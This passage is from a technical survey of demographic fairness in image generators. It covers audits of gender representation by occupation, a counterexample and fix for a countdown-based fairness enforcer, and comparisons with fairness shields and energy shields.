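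*Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compares four versions of Stable Diffusion with OpenAI's GPT-image-1 on five occupations. Overall, the Stable Diffusion models drew men in 84.5% of their pictures and GPT-image-1 in 68.5%, but the results differed greatly between occupations. GPT-image-1 drew men in 80% of its pictures of programmers, compared with 97 to 100% for the older models. All five models drew only men as construction workers. GPT-image-1 drew men in 35% of its pictures of nurses, the same share as Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest of the four. The comparison is preliminary because it used a single prompt and only 20 GPT-image-1 pictures per occupation, so each of these percentages could be off by about 20 points. Still, the differences between occupations support judging fairness separately for each condition.

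In some audits, a group never appears. *Seeing Is Believing?* compares pictures of doctors in 30 specialties, generated by Deep AI and Microsoft Designer, with the workforce of the National Health Service in England. Men made up 82% of the pictures and 47% of the workforce. Neither platform produced a female general practitioner, urologist or trauma and orthopaedic surgeon, and Deep AI showed no women in 9 of the 30 specialties, so the sequences for those specialties fail even eventual appearance.

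The result for eye doctors was quite different. *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists* reports that men made up 69% of the people in AI-generated pictures, 64% in pictures from search engines and 73% of the US profession. The AI pictures are therefore biased towards men if the standard is parity, and slightly towards women if the standard is the workforce. According to the study, the right standard depends on what the picture is for.

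The largest of these audits, *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), covers 51,300 images from 27 systems, including recent models such as GPT Image 2, Nano Banana Pro and Midjourney v8. Most of its prompts specify demographic group, sex and occupation, so those images cannot show which groups a model favours by default. The remaining prompts omit one of these terms to test for such defaults. Every prompt also asks for a person facing the camera with the whole face visible, which should greatly reduce the number of unrecognisable people. The design calls for only five images per combination of terms, which is enough to estimate shares by pooling many combinations, but a sequence of five images cannot test any bound above 4.

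### What appearances leave out

All these measurements count each appearance as a benefit to the group, which is plausible for pictures of business leaders but doubtful for pictures of poor people. If a generator draws women in half of its pictures of poverty instead of a tenth, women become more visible, but viewers may also associate them more with poverty. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, argue that valid measurement requires specifying what the harm or benefit is, which differences between people should not affect it, and which differences can justify unequal treatment. A bound on appearances addresses only the second of these directly. Further argument is needed to show that the scarcity of women in DALL·E 3's pictures of poor people is unfair to women.

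Counting how often each group appears also doesn't measure how well a model draws it. In *Equalized Generative Treatment*, Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec (2026) prove that a model can generate groups in exactly the right proportions and still do much worse on one of them. They measure how far a group's generated pictures are from real ones with an f-divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they move apart. In their example with two equally large groups, an overall divergence of 1 can be the average of 0.02 for one group and 1.98 for the other. Their criterion requires the divergences of any two groups to differ by at most a small amount δ.

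They then tested real models, first discarding surplus outputs to bring the shares of men and women to their targets. They measured precision, which is roughly the share of outputs that look realistic, and recall, the share of real-world variety that the model can reproduce. For faces, the gaps between men and women reached 3.2 percentage points in precision and 7.7 in recall. For short biographies written by language models, they reached about 25 and 15 points. In most cases the outputs for women were more realistic but less varied. A generator that drew nearly the same young woman in every fifth image would show too little variety among women but still satisfy a bound of 5, because the concept grouping function returns 1 each time she appears.

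Vérine and colleagues reduce the gaps by further training the model on whichever group it currently handles worst. In one face model, the combined gap in precision and recall fell from 2.2 points to 0.3, but recall for the better-served group dropped from 91.7% to 86.6%. The method also requires access to the model's training.

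## How the enforcement algorithm works and when its guarantee holds

Cheng and colleagues place their enforcer between the users and the generator. It tracks which groups have appeared and adds an instruction to a prompt when a group is about to miss its deadline. They aim for "minimum interference", so the algorithm leaves prompts alone for as long as it can. A simpler scheme would dictate the group for every image in a fixed rotation, for example child, adult, elderly person and then child again. This would satisfy any bounds at least as large as the number of groups, but it would override every neutral request.

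### One countdown for each group

The enforcer keeps a countdown for each group, which starts at the group's bound β. A countdown of 3 means that the group must appear in one of the next three relevant images. For each request, the August 2024 algorithm goes through these steps:

1. Check the prompt. If it does not ask for the condition, or already steers towards a group, the generator draws the image as usual and the countdowns stay as they are.
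2. Look for k groups whose countdowns all equal k, starting with the largest possible k.
3. If there are such groups, pick one at random and add an instruction to show it.
4. Generate the image and classify it.
5. Reset the countdown of the group in the image to its bound, and lower all other countdowns by one.

Without the prompt check, a user who asked for a poor young lady might get a picture of a man. The second step looks ahead because each image shows only one group. If three groups are all due within three images, each image has to show a different one. If the enforcer waited until all three countdowns reached 1, it could show only one of the groups in time.

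The authors' example has four demographic groups, a common bound of 50 and a generator that keeps drawing Asian people. The countdowns develop as follows:

| Images so far | Asian | Caucasian | African American | Latino | Next image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | no instruction |
| 47 | 50 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Caucasian, by instruction |
| 48 | 49 | 50 | 2 | 2 | Latino, by instruction |
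| 49 | 48 | 49 | 1 | 50 | African American, by instruction |
| 50 | 47 | 48 | 50 | 49 | no instruction |

If the generator goes back to producing only images of Asian people, the enforcer next changes the prompts for images 98, 99 and 100. It changes three prompts in every 50, so the shares settle at 94% for Asian people and 2% for each of the other three groups. This is the smallest correction of this generator that the definition permits.

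The algorithm intervenes more often when the bounds are tighter. With two genders and a common bound of 5, it intervenes whenever four people of the same gender have appeared in a row. If a generator draws women 20% of the time, the algorithm would send an instruction with about 12% of prompts, and the share of women would rise to about 30%. Even with a perfectly balanced generator, it would send an instruction with one prompt in fifteen on average, because runs of four occur by chance.

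### Why it works with equal bounds

Cheng and colleagues do not include a proof that the algorithm keeps to its bounds, but there is a short one for the case where all groups share the same bound. In that case, a group's countdown depends only on when the group last appeared. Two groups cannot appear in the same image, so groups that have already appeared always have different countdowns. Groups that have not yet appeared share a countdown, which is lower than the others because it has never been reset.

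Ties can therefore arise only among groups that have not yet appeared. If u groups are still missing when their countdown reaches u, the test detects them, and the enforcer shows them one after another in the next u images. From then on all countdowns differ, so no two groups can reach 1 at the same time, and the enforcer can show each group at the last permitted image.

### Why it fails with unequal bounds

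The August 2024 text lets each group have its own bound but still tests for k countdowns that all equal k. With this test, the steps as printed can fail. For example, suppose four groups have bounds of 5, 6, 6 and 100, and the generator draws only group 4 unless it receives an instruction. All the bounds exceed the number of groups, as the authors require, and rotating through the four groups would satisfy them.

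| Images so far | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Groups the test finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 100 | none |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 100 | none |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 100 | 2 and 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 99 | 3 |
| 6 | −1 | 5 | 6 | 98 | none |

After three images, groups 1, 2 and 3 are all due within the next three, so the enforcer has to act at once. But their countdowns are 2, 3 and 3, and the test checks for three 3s or two 2s. Neither is present, so the generator is free to draw group 4 again. Three groups are now due within two images, so one must miss its deadline. Because the test checks larger values of k first, the enforcer picks group 2 or 3 (the table assumes group 2), and group 1 misses its deadline.

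Group 1 can then no longer be selected, because its countdown has fallen to 0 and keeps falling, while the test only includes countdowns of 1 or more. The sequence repeats every six images, with four from group 4 and one each from groups 2 and 3, so group 1 never appears, even though it has the strictest bound.

The second version of the preprint already had this test, but it used a single bound for all groups, and the test is correct in that case. The counterexample applies to the August 2024 algorithm but may not apply to the one in the published paper.

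A small change would fix the algorithm. The enforcer should act when at least k countdowns are k *or less*, and should always choose the group with the lowest countdown. In the example, it would act after the third image and show groups 1, 2 and 3 in the fourth, fifth and sixth images, all on time.

This rule works for any bounds that are at least as large as the number of groups. A situation is safe if, for every k, at most k groups are due within the next k images. The starting situation is safe because every bound is large enough. As long as fewer than k groups are due within the next k images, for every k, the generator can draw anything and the situation stays safe. Once exactly k groups are due within the next k images for some k, the enforcer shows the most urgent one, which leaves at most k − 1 groups for the remaining k − 1 images. The group just shown gets a countdown at least as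 large as the number of groups, so it can't make the situation unsafe.

### What the guarantee assumes

Even with equal bounds, the guarantee holds only if the prompt check and the classifier are perfect and the generator follows every added instruction. The enforcer adds an instruction only at the last permitted image, so if that instruction fails, it cannot try again before the bound is broken. In the example with a bound of 50, the enforcer adds an instruction to 6% of prompts. If 5% of these instructions fail, about one image in 333 will break a bound.

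The printed algorithm makes such a failure worse, because here too the missed group's countdown drops to 0 and the enforcer never tries that group again. The group returns only if the generator happens to draw it unprompted. If the generator otherwise draws only Asian people, all three other groups would have disappeared after about 1,800 images on average.

The enforcer would miss far fewer deadlines if it started slightly earlier. Suppose it uses the repaired rule and works towards a bound of 48 when the real bound is 50. It then has five images to show three groups, and it misses a deadline only if at least three of the five attempts fail. At a failure rate of 5%, that would happen about once in 40,000 images, and the share of prompts with an instruction would rise only from 6% to 6.6%. This assumes that failures are independent. Starting early would not help if the generator's content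 filter always rejected a certain instruction.

Classifier errors are harder to notice. Suppose a generator draws only men unless told otherwise, and the bound for women is 10. If the classifier mistakes 5% of the men for women, each mistake resets the countdown for women, and about 37% of the gaps between images that actually show women will exceed the bound. The monitor would report no violation, because it relies on the same classifier.

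The prompt check narrows what the guarantee covers. Bounded repeated appearance counts every relevant image, but the enforcer ignores images from biased prompts, so it keeps the bound only among neutral requests. If nine out of ten requests for a poor person specify a man, ten neutral requests are spread over about a hundred images, so a bound of 10 allows women to appear about a hundred images apart. Leaving those images out of the count is still better than overriding what users explicitly ask for.

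The enforcer must also determine whether a request meets the condition before there is an image to classify, so it has to use the prompt, even though the definition is based on the finished image. It handles requests one at a time, but a busy service generates many images at once, and the countdowns would not yet include those still in progress.

### What the trials show

Cheng and colleagues report two examples of enforcement. In one, from the second version of the preprint, they set a bound of 3 for gender. The enforcer intervened at the fourth image by adding "The person has a strong male looking" to the neutral prompt, and the resulting image showed a man. The algorithm should intervene at the fourth image if the first image shows a man and the next two show women.

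The August 2024 text adds a row of pictures of overweight people from GLM-4, the model that drew almost only white people for this prompt. With enforcement, the row is visibly more varied, and the authors call its demographic fairness "substantially superior". They also built a complete service: the language model Gemma 2 handles the prompts, Stable Diffusion draws the images and moondream classifies them.

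These examples show that the parts can work together and that GLM-4 can follow such instructions. Neither 2024 text reports how often an instruction failed, and the guarantee depends on that rate. The second version concludes that "inherent biases can be effectively managed", but a couple of successful sequences are too little evidence for that. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of instructions fail, a team would need 59 successes in a row. That would take about a thousand images with a bound of 50 and the generator from the authors' example, or fewer than 200 with a bound of 3 and a generator that otherwise draws only men.

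### Enforcers that control averages

Other researchers in runtime verification enforce fairness by keeping an average within a target range. *Algorithmic fairness* models this with coin tosses and distinguishes two methods: an enforcer can change the coin before the toss or overwrite the result afterwards. The countdown enforcer changes the coin, because its added instruction alters the odds for the next image. But its guarantee is about the result, so the guarantee holds only if the instruction raises the probability of the required result to 100%. Checking each image and redrawing any that fail before the user sees them would be closer to overwriting the result. With a 5% failure rate and up to two redraws, only one instruction in 8,000 would fail.

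The simplest enforcer in *Algorithmic fairness* returns heads whenever the share of heads so far is at or below the target, and tails otherwise. It works for any sequence of coins but does not use what the coins show, much like a fixed rotation of groups. The paper proves that the toss at position t can change the average by at most 1/t, so a long imbalance takes a long time to correct, whereas a countdown restarts after a single picture. For example, if 200 of the first 1,000 pictures show women, the next 333 would all have to show women to bring the share up to 40%.

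*Fairness Shields* (2024) describes a different method with the same name as Cheng and colleagues' system. This method changes individual decisions, with a penalty for each change. One type of shield, FinHzn, guarantees fairness at the end of every run of a fixed length. Three others work period by period, and their guarantees need mild assumptions about how rarely members of each group appear. All four use dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last decision to find the course with the lowest penalty.

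Planning for every possible history of decisions would take exponential time. But a share depends only on how many decisions went each way, not their order. A hundred yes/no decisions have 2¹⁰⁰ possible histories but only 101 possible totals, and an abstraction of this general kind reduces the work to polynomial time. The shield requires an estimate of how likely each kind of case is. If the estimate is wrong, the shield's changes may be more undesirable overall than necessary, but the fairness guarantee still holds. The countdown enforcer needs no such estimate, and it treats all changes to prompts as equally undesirable.

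In *Energy Shields for Fairness*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) criticise earlier shields for switching abruptly between doing nothing and taking full control. They call *Fairness Shields* the only previous work to enforce fairness at runtime, overlooking the April 2024 preprint by Cheng and colleagues. Their criticism also applies to the countdown enforcer, which does nothing for 47 images and then dictates the next three in the example with a bound of 50.

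An energy shield intervenes at random instead, and more often the further the average has moved from a chosen point. The probability of intervening comes from a bowl-shaped "energy function". One family of such functions has the form

ζ(x) = ρ(1 − e^(−σ(x − κ)²)),

where x is the average so far, κ is the point at the bottom of the bowl, and ρ and σ set its height and steepness.

Cano and colleagues use online advertising as their example, but the same rule could apply to pictures of women and men. With κ = 0.5, ρ = 1 and σ = 100, the shield would replace a man with a woman 22% of the time when women's share so far is 45%, and 63% of the time when it is 40%. If the unaided generator draws women 20% of the time, the share settles at about 44%, with the shield changing about 24% of the pictures. The share stays below 50% because the shield intervenes less often as the share approaches that point.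 A larger σ would bring the share closer to 50%, but to reach it the operator would have to raise κ, in this case to about 0.57.

The authors prove two kinds of guarantee, each with a small permitted probability of error. After a starting period, the average stays within a wider range that users will tolerate, and in the long run it settles within a narrower range that they want. In the basic version, the shield must be given the generator's own probability, which must stay fixed. The authors extend the method to unknown probabilities, which the shield estimates while running, and to changing ones, for which the guarantees are weaker. A company that retrains its image model every few weeks would get only these weaker guarantees. The countdown enforcer would still work, as long as the new model followed its instructions.

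Neither method can replace the other. In the example above, the energy shield raises women's share to 44%, whereas a countdown with a bound of 5 raises it only to about 30%. But once the average has settled, the energy shield's strength hardly changes from one picture to the next, so runs still occur much as they would by chance. A run of five pictures without a woman would occur after about 39 pictures on average, while the countdown prevents such runs.
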